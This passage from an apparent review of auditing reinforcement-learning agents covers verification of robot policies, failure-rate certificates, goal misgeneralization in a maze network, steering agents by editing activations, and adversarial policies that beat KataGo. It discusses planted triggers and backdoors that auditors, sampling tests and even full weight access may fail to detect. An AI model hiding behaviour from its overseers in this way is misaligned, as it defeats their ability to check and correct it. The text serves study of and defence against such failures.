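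These bounds depend on what Shihab and colleagues call *sparse signatures*, meaning that only a few candidate policies do anything unusual in any one state. If up to *b* candidates can give an unusual answer to the same query, the chance of success is at most (*nb* + 1)/*M*. With *M* = 1,000 and *b* = 10, the minimum for a 90% chance falls from 899 queries to 90. Shihab and colleagues built the hidden-branch environment to have sparse signatures and do not claim that ordinary environments have them. They also assume that the auditor can only query the policy.

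The counterexample is a gridworld in which the agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. An 8×8 board has 3,432 shortest routes, all with the same reward. The auditor asks what the agent does at the start, moves to the next cell, asks again, and knows the whole route after 14 queries. A hidden-branch problem with 3,432 candidates would take 3,088 queries for a 90% chance of finding the right one. The board needs far fewer queries because half the routes begin by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half of the candidates.

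Shihab and colleagues also consider an auditor who receives a list of representative policies and a set of states that tells them apart. Because the auditor then only has to query those states, the researchers conclude that the difficulty lies in drawing up the list. That conclusion does not fit their own hidden-branch problem, in which the auditor knows every candidate from the start and still needs about *M* queries.

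Whoever plants a trigger wants the agent to act normally everywhere else, so a planted trigger resembles a hidden branch more than a route across a board. The search for one can still be much shorter than the hidden-branch bound suggests, because a real network uses the same weights in every situation, and training on one input often changes its response to similar ones. PolicyCleanse, for example, often found movements that differed from the planted trigger but also made the robot collapse. When many inputs set off the same behaviour, an auditor needs to find only one of them.

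### What holding the weights changes

An auditor with the weights of a small policy network can calculate its action probabilities in any state exactly, without sampling noise. The auditor can also follow gradients toward inputs that cause unwanted behaviour instead of trying inputs blindly. The largest change is that the auditor can reason about a whole region of inputs at once. This is called *formal verification*, and it can prove that a behaviour never occurs in that region, even if the region contains infinitely many inputs.

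Many small policies consist of weighted sums followed by a switch called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any fixed combination of on and off switches, the network's outputs are linear functions of its inputs, and standard methods can determine whether any input in the region produces the forbidden action. A network with 32 switches has up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on–off combinations, so a verifier uses bounds to avoid checking most of them. For example, suppose a unit computes 2*x* − 3*y*, with *x* between 0.2 and 1 and *y* between 0 and 0.1. Its value lies between 0.1 and 2, so the switch is always on and the verifier can ignore the "off" case. If the bounds don't determine whether a switch is on or off, the verifier splits the problem in two and continues with each half. If it finishes, it has either found an input that breaks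 the rule or proved that there isn't one.

If a small network of this kind had learned one of the hidden-branch policies, an auditor could use the verifier to check whether the agent plays action 1 on any branch. That single check would replace up to *M* queries, although it might take a lot of computation.

### A check of 780 robot policies

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. The robot's network receives nine numbers: seven distance readings from laser sensors, plus the target's direction and distance. These pass through two layers of 16 units to three outputs, one each for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest output.

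The team trained 260 policies with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept only policies that succeeded at least 96% of the time during training. They then checked each policy for six faults. Three were collisions, in which the robot drives into an obstacle ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right, although it has room to turn. The other three were endless loops, in which the robot alternates between left and right turns, spins left or spins right.

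For the obstacle straight ahead, the verifier had to search this region:

- the front sensor reads between 0.135 and 0.185 metres;
- the other six sensors read between 0.2 metres and their one-metre maximum;
- the target is in any direction and has not yet been reached.

The question was whether any input in the region makes "forward" the highest output. An answer of "no" applies to every combination of readings in the region, which no number of test drives could establish.

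All 780 policies had looked good in training, but 752 had at least one of the collision faults, and 778 had at least one of the six faults. The two that passed every check were both trained with PPO. Tests on a physical robot confirmed that policies the verifier had flagged were flawed. These results don't show how often the faults occur. A policy that succeeds in 96% of its training episodes can still have a collision fault if the readings that trigger it are rare.

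A gradient-based search on the same collision questions found 1,421 violations, while the verifier found 2,126, so an auditor who relied on the gradient search would have missed a third of them. The gradient search also can't prove that a fault is absent, whereas the verifier reported no violation in the other 214 cases.

Those 214 results don't rule out every decision to drive into an obstacle. To compare the three algorithms fairly, Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if the output for "forward" beat the others by a set margin. That margin was larger than the gap between the top two outputs in 75% of ordinary decisions. But the robot drives forward whenever the "forward" output is highest, so a policy that passed could still drive into an obstacle when "forward" wins by less than the margin. A pass with the margin set to zero would rule out those collisions too, though presumably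 fewer policies would pass.

Running time depended mostly on how many steps the verifier had to consider. Collision checks cover one decision and usually finished within seconds. Checks for alternating turns cover two decisions and usually took minutes. Checks for a full spin, which is twelve turns of 30°, usually took hours, and about 29% of them reached the 12-hour limit without an answer.

Amir and colleagues also compared policies from different points in the same training run. On the spinning checks, they found 21 cases among the DDQN policies and one among the PPO policies in which a policy passed and a later one from the same run failed. This shows that a proof about a policy can also stop holding when training continues.

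### What a proof needs besides the weights

The Turtlebot's weights, like the lava agent's, don't show what the inputs and outputs stand for. Amir and colleagues knew what they stood for, and also knew the robot's size and how far it moves in one step (5 centimetres). An auditor with only the weights could prove that output 0 is never the highest in some region of inputs, but couldn't conclude that the robot avoids collisions.

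Checking for loops also requires a model of what the robot will sense next. Amir and colleagues kept this simple by placing the sensors 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. After a right turn, each reading moves one place over, and only one reading is new. This works as long as nothing else in the room moves. They had no equally simple way to predict the readings after a move forward, so they checked only for loops in which the robot stays in place.

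The same division applies across the field. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that an auditor can check single decisions without a model of the environment, but needs the environment's dynamics, or at least a cautious approximation of them, to check behaviour over many steps. An auditor who has the weights but not the environment can therefore more easily prove that the agent never chooses a particular action when it observes a particular input than that it never ends up in the lava.

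### How far verification scales

The robot's network has fewer than 500 weights. Amir and colleagues used 16 units per layer instead of the 64 in earlier work, partly to speed up verification. Marzari and colleagues note that in the worst case the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. Mapping every unsafe input is even harder than finding one. In a benchmark they report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe inputs of one aircraft-collision network, while an approximate method found about 91% of them in 13 seconds.

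Verifiers have improved a lot. One standard test, ACAS Xu, uses networks of about 13,000 weights that advise aircraft on how to avoid each other. Checks on these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that each check now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but the checks on it cover small changes to the pixels of individual images, which is much narrower than covering every situation a robot might meet.

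Current verifiers are far from being able to handle large language models. These models are transformers, and the competition's image-recognition transformers have at most 76,000 weights because the people who proposed them deliberately cut the number of layers. *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion weights. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, networks with memory and groups of interacting agents as open problems. Even with a fast enough verifier, an auditor would have to define the inputs to check. "An obstacle within 18.5 centimetres" is a range of numbers, but nobody has a comparable definition of "a request that would lead to harm".

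Better software can't remove every obstacle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide behaviour in some kinds of network so that no efficient method can find it, even with all the weights.

### Certifying a failure rate by sampling

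Without a proof, an auditor can still run the agent many times and put an upper limit on how often it fails. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an acceptance test for a client who buys a policy and can only send it observations and receive actions. The client supplies a simulator, a definition of success, and a safety cost with a maximum per episode. An episode fails if the agent doesn't complete the task or exceeds the maximum cost. A policy passes if the client can be 90% confident that its true failure rate is at most 5%.

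The rule combines the two kinds of failure because measuring only one can be misleading. In a simulated car task, a policy trained with PPO completed the task in all 10,000 test episodes but exceeded the safety limit in about 20% of them. Of the twelve policies that GS and colleagues tested without added noise, two passed. The best, which controlled an ant-shaped robot, failed in 0.81% of episodes, giving an upper limit of 1.04% on its true failure rate. A car policy that failed in 4.60% of episodes was rejected because its upper limit was 5.10%.

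With no failures, 45 episodes are enough to pass a test like this at the 5% threshold, by the same reasoning as the zero-failures bound but at 90% confidence. The number of episodes needed rises quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the threshold, and a policy that fails 100 times needs at least 2,275 episodes to pass. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, so the method also works for agents far too large to verify.

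The certificate applies only to the conditions of the test. One policy for driving a simulated robot to a goal passed, with failures in 2.87% of ordinary episodes. Random disturbances to its actions had little effect on its failure rate, but when GS and colleagues added noise at 5% of each reading's range to its observations, it failed in 39% of episodes.

The client's choice of safety limit can matter just as much. GS and colleagues trained the ant policy with a cost limit of 25 per episode and certified it with a limit of 100. Across nine tests with small disturbances, the upper bound on its failure rate averaged 3% with the limit of 100 and 80% with the limit of 25. An outsider who doesn't know the developer's training limit could easily choose one that makes the same agent look safe or unsafe.

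Sampling is weakest against the rare triggers that make the hidden-branch problem hard. If an agent misbehaves only when it sees one particular colour pattern out of 1,953,125, and the patterns appear at random, 10,000 episodes have about a 0.5% chance of including that pattern, so a poisoned agent that is otherwise competent would almost certainly get the same certificate as a clean one.

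## Reading the goals of a maze-solving network

A certificate or a proof covers only situations that someone specified in advance. To predict what an agent will do in other situations, an auditor would like to know its goals. Researchers have tried to identify the goals of a small network that moves a mouse through mazes toward a piece of cheese.

The network comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The team trained fifteen versions, each of which had 3.5 million weights and received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. For the first version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner of the maze. For the others, it was somewhere in a square region at that corner, whose size ranged from 2×2 to 15×15 depending on the version.

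When the researchers moved the cheese, an agent that had always found it in the corner still went to the corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal during training.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the version with the 5×5 region. They had not trained it, so their work resembles an outside audit, although they knew a lot that they could not have learned from the weights.

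### Cheese or corner

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first, then split at a *decision square*. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs with a decision square and the cheese outside the 5×5 region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

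A logistic regression predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right square, in a straight line;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps;
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese, so the agent's choice depends partly on the layout of the maze.

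Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts, and that cheese attracts it more when it looks close, even if the path to it is long. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the regression's accuracy only to 81.7%. When they repeated the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, this distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The other two distances had effects in the same direction in all 13.

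### Channels that follow the cheese

The network's activations are arranged in *channels*, grids of numbers that work like low-resolution maps of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues placed the cheese in different squares and found 11 channels where high values appeared at the cheese's location.

To test whether the agent uses this information, they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a run in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

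A second measurement gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Other maze has cheese in the same place | Other maze chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 channels picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters for the 11 channels and not for the random ones. But replacing the cheese channels' values had a fairly large effect even when the new values matched the cheese's actual position. The channels probably carry other information too, so "cheese channel" is only an approximate label.

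### Steering the agent by editing activations

*Activation steering* means changing a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, to change its behaviour in a chosen way. In the simplest version, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one cheese channel to 5.5, at the position corresponding to a target square. The agent often went toward that square and ignored the real cheese.

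They measured the effect as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the target. For a two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, the score averaged 0.647 over all target squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These scores are geometric means of the probability of each step, not success rates. If a ten-step path has a score of 0.647, the agent follows it without deviating only about 1.3% of the time (0.647^10), though it may still arrive after a detour. Targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner were harder to reach. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also process the cheese's position in ways the researchers had not found.

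They also steered with differences between runs. To make a *cheese vector*, they recorded the activations *a* at the start of a maze with cheese, and subtracted the activations from the same maze without it. They then added a multiple of this vector *v* at every step:

*a*′ = *a* + *αv*

Subtracting the cheese vector (*α* = −1) made the agent much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but adding it (*α* = +1) changed little. A similar vector for the corner was made by opening a path to a higher top-right square. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

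In most of the mazes shown, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. This suggests that the edit removes information about where the cheese is and leaves the attraction to cheese intact. An agent that avoided cheese would also need to represent where the cheese is. These channels can be called part of a goal because the agent moves toward the place they mark.

### What the researchers knew besides the weights

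Mini and colleagues knew where the cheese had been during training, and this shaped what they tested. They measured distances between five pairs of landmarks, and four of those pairs included the corner or the 5×5 region. An auditor with the maze simulator but no training history might have seen an agent that usually finds the cheese and sometimes gets lost. Removing the cheese would have been a good way to discover the agent's pull toward the top right, but the auditor would have needed a reason to try it.

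The auditor could hardly have recognised what the 11 channels track without the simulator, because these weights, like the lava agent's, don't show what the inputs represent. But the simulator is a modified version of Procgen, a public benchmark, so an auditor who knew the agent's origin could have rebuilt it.

The other fourteen networks are good evidence that the cheese's placement in training affected the pull toward the corner. The two trained with the smallest cheese regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, while those trained with larger regions did. The agent always starts at the bottom left, so a learned tendency to move away from its starting point would not alone explain this difference.

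Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar pattern in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on the normal game ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. When the researchers trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, it collected coins anywhere in the level. The 5×5 region also covers 20% of the width and height of the largest mazes, yet the maze agent still often missed the cheese. An auditor who knows how varied the training was therefore still has to test what the agent learned.

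The order of training can matter as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent's choices on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object one score predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object in an unseen pair the agent would choose more often.

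An auditor with the simulator could measure such preferences without knowing how the network was trained. Explaining them is harder, because attractions learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second did not reward them. When the two objects shared a shape or colour, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. An auditor who knew only about the last stage would therefore explain the preferences incompletely, and could easily explain them incorrectly.

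### Why behaviour does not reveal the reward

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the rules "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" give the same reward in every training maze. If it is always in the top-right 5×5 region, "reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese, but only if it is in the top-right region" also give the same reward. Outsiders therefore can't tell from behaviour in training mazes which rule the developer used. Moving the cheese shows which rule describes the agent better, but the agent may have learned something other than the rule that trained it. For example, the 5×5 agent was rewarded for reaching the cheese, but it often goes elsewhere.

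Some rewards are impossible to tell apart even with tests in every situation. Let *R* be the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′, and let *γ* be the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its *potential* (zero for states that end the episode), and define a new reward:

*R*′ = *R* + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

This is *potential shaping*. For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and at each step the agent can stay or switch. Let *γ* = 0.5, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4.

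| Move | *R* | *R*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 3 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4 |

Going to B and staying there is the best plan under both *R* and *R*′, even though being in B gives a reward of 1 per step under *R* and staying there gives −1 per step under *R*′. Starting from A, this plan earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 under *R* and 3 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 2 under *R*′. Starting from B, every plan earns exactly 4 less under *R*′, so the ranking of plans doesn't change. In general, the potentials of all later states cancel out, leaving only the starting state's potential, which the agent can't affect.

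Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of the reward an observer could recover with unlimited data. The answer depends on how the agent chooses:

- If it always takes a best action, and takes each best action some of the time, the observer can't distinguish between rewards that make the same actions best. This is an even larger set than potential shaping produces.
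- If it makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often according to a known exponential formula, the mistakes reveal how much worse the other actions are. The observer then can't detect potential shaping, or a redistribution of reward among the possible results of one action that keeps the average the same.

The uncertainty gets worse when the environment changes. An agent in a maze never walks through a wall, so its reward for doing so could be any number. If someone opens a gap in that wall, we can't tell from the agent's earlier behaviour whether its reward would favour going through. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained wherever the same action has a different result in another environment.

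These results assume that the observer knows how the environment works and how rational the agent is. An auditor of the maze network couldn't assume that the network chooses optimally, so the reward would be harder to recover than the theorems suggest.

Some checkpoints contain a *Q-function* as well as the agent's choices. It gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect after taking an action and then following its policy. Skalse and colleagues show that knowing the Q-function rules out potential shaping. If every action has only one possible result, the reward for a move equals its Q-value minus *γ* times the value of the next state. In the example, an agent that goes to B and stays there has a Q-value of 2 for moving from A to B under both rewards, but the value of B is 2 under *R* and −2 under *R*′. The formula therefore recovers the correct rewards for the move, 2 − 0.5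 × 2 = 1 under *R* and 2 − 0.5 × (−2) = 3 under *R*′.

The DDQN robot policies that Amir and colleagues verified output estimates of Q-values. An auditor with such a network, the environment and *γ* could try to estimate the training reward from its outputs, though the estimates may be poor in situations that were rare in training.

Knowing the reward would still not be enough to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical agent that knows the effect of each treatment in its usual patients. An observer sees all its decisions and how well they turn out. The agent is then given new patients, who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The observer can't predict which treatment the agent will choose for them, because two possible internal models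 of the disease fit everything seen so far and each makes a different treatment better. In other cases the observed data rule out some actions, which is more likely if that blood pressure was already common among the usual patients.

An auditor can still make claims about an agent's goals if each claim is tied to specific situations and tests. "This agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes" is a claim about a rate that doesn't depend on the reward. "Editing this activation makes the agent more likely to go to the marked square" is a claim about cause and effect inside the network, and anyone with the checkpoint and simulator can check it. "The agent was trained to reach cheese" needs evidence from training. "The agent's real goal is cheese" goes beyond all of this evidence, because it covers behaviour in environments that nobody has tried.

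### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Later researchers looked for plans, which are easier to test than goals because the agent's next moves show whether they identified the plan correctly. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on the game without giving it a planning procedure. The network keeps its activations from one move to the next and updates them three times per move.

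Researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that each take the 32 activations for one square as input. One set of probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

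Bush and colleagues then used the probes to steer the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. Interventions on the agent's own path succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Interventions on a box's path succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

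This is strong evidence that the agent uses these representations. A control is necessary because random vectors applied to the right squares sometimes changed the route. The 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs, so the test is narrower than one with 200 different designs.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a public Sokoban network of the same type and found they could read its plans without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as *path channels*, in which a high value on a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels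 reduced it by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared ways of forcing the agent to make a different move. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and the probe 20.7%. They conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion is fair for the agent's movements but too strong for boxes, where the probe did almost as well.

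The weights show how the network builds a plan. Some of them extend a route forward from a box, and others extend it backward from a target, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that erase routes leading into them. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40×40 level. An auditor who tested only the original network could have underestimated what it could do after a small edit.

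Reading the agent's plan did not reveal its reward. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, but the values in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer one. They could compare the channels with the reward only because they already knew it.

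The probes have since revealed differences between networks that performance alone would not. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied them to new Sokoban networks with nearly identical solve rates. A four-layer network started with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the following moves.

AI agents can now do part of this kind of inspection. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of six agents, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a trained Sokoban checkpoint and its environment, and asked them whether the network plans. The agents had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' results into 11 findings, and the groups recovered 75.8% of these on average. They did best at finding representations, did worse at using them to change the network's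 behaviour, and missed that the network searches from both ends.

Bush and colleagues' paper was already public, so it may have been in the models' training data. But two other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19%, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result. All the systems had access to the environment, and the question specified what to look for.

### Transplanting goals in Craftax

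The same methods failed on a transformer agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes could predict from the agent's activations which of several goals it was about to pursue, but probes given only the game state did just as well. The game state usually makes the next sensible goal obvious, so the probes' accuracy was no evidence that the agent represents a goal. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations also did not redirect the agent. An auditor who hadn't compared the two kinds of probes could have reported a goal representation that the evidence doesn't support.

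Changing the weights worked better. The experimenter trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and then transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original do as well on the new task as the copy. The experimenter took this as a sign that the agent had separate reflexes for separate goals, and found no general planner that could be directed at a new goal. Because the method requires the environment and new training for each goal, an auditor can use it to learn how few weights must change to redirect an agent, but not which goals the released agent already pursues.

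## Go, Atari and robot policies in changed situations

An auditor who can't read an agent's goals from its network can still change the agent's surroundings and see whether it keeps doing its job. The auditor needs an environment to run the agent in, which is easy to get for some agents. Go is the clearest case, because anyone can look up the rules and program them.

KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to find its weaknesses, and the best of them beat it in more than 97% of games.

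### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. When both players pass, the game ends and the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, the program uses these outputs to search through possible continuations, and each *visit* adds one position to the search.

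Wang and colleagues gave their attacker grey-box access. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights or gradients, so it had less than anyone who downloads KataGo. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Training worked as follows:

1. The attacker starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. Before each move, the attacker searches ahead. It uses its own network for its own future moves and KataGo's network for the replies, so it plans against its actual opponent.
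3. The attacker learns only from its own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, it faces a later, stronger KataGo checkpoint. After it reaches the strongest one, KataGo gets more and more visits.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, those stones kept the territory from counting. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, which would have given KataGo the win, so this failure depends on the scoring rules.

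The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the first attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. These are its results against the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
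| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best humans. Extra search helps, but it isn't a practical defence because 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rates are also imprecise. With only 50 games, the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

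### The ring of stones

The second attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. This differs from the maze agent's goal misgeneralization because KataGo still picks moves it rates as likely to win, but the ratings are badly wrong.

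The attacker loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat, so it must be beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. A win by a better Go player would show only that KataGo isn't perfect.

People can exploit it too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a huge advantage. As a rough comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone advantage, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. The KataGo versions and time limits differed.

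People have since used the ring to beat several other Go programs, including FineArt, whose code and weights are not public. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Studying an open checkpoint can therefore reveal a weakness in a closed system, but someone still has to test the closed system to confirm it.

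Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one and broke it in the other. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. Later training against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This links those channels to the weakness but doesn't explain why the network misjudges rings.

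### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even though the network used only 32 visits. The zero-failures formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 6% on KataGo's loss rate, but only against that attacker. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now used 4,096 visits.

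Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and beat them all. KataGo used 65,536 visits in each of these results:

- The developer kept adding ring positions to KataGo's training. A new attacker won 56% of games against the network from May 2024.
- The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of games against the last defender.
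- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. An attacker won 78% of games.

The defences made attacks harder. The defender trained over nine rounds rarely lost to attackers it had trained against. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings, so removing the known weakness would not have removed this one. The attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against a network from December 2023 at 512 visits.

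Tseng and colleagues also used the transformer to test whether convolution causes the weakness. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that they learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings. The transformer, trained through self-play, had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents with the same blind spots.

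The experiment shows that the weakness can arise without convolution, but convolution may still make it worse. The paper cites a hybrid of the two designs that was more robust than a similar-sized convolutional network, though still vulnerable. KataGo's weights alone could not have shown that the weakness can arise without convolution. Showing this required training a new network, which took 563 GPU-days.

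The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the program has continued to train since. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the current version to find out whether it still has the weakness, because so far every defence that seemed to work against old attackers has failed against new ones.

### Why the rules of Go were enough

Wang and colleagues didn't need the developer's training environment, because any program that follows the rules of Go allows the same moves and declares the same winner. The rules also determine the reward, since KataGo was trained to win. The researchers still had to use the right version of the rules, as the passing trick shows.

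The developer had also published more than most developers do. KataGo's code shows how to convert a board into the network's inputs and how the search works, and its entire training history is public. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker against early checkpoints first, because an attacker that starts with random play would lose almost every game against the final network and learn slowly. This would have been harder if the developer had released only one checkpoint.

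The claim is only that this strategy beats KataGo at these settings. The researchers published the code and many game records, and KataGo's developer independently confirmed the weakness.

The 97.3% win rate is not KataGo's failure rate in ordinary play, because the attacker sets out to create a ring in every game. In ordinary play, the rate of such losses depends on two things:

rate of ring losses = (share of games with a dangerous ring) × (share of those that KataGo loses because of it)

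If one ordinary game in 10,000 contained a dangerous ring and KataGo lost all of those games, it would lose 0.01% of ordinary games this way. The attack doesn't show how often such rings occur in ordinary games. They are probably rare, since people had used KataGo since 2019 and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. But a low rate in ordinary games offers little protection against a motivated opponent, who can now create the ring on purpose.

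### Atari games made easier

Atari games are another ready-made environment. The original games' code is proprietary, but anyone can run them in an emulator and change the console's memory during play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to create HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on 33 games. Most of the agents tested in the paper came from public repositories.

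Blüml and colleagues mostly made the games easier, because an agent's failure in a harder game may be due only to the added difficulty. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, they stopped the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player.

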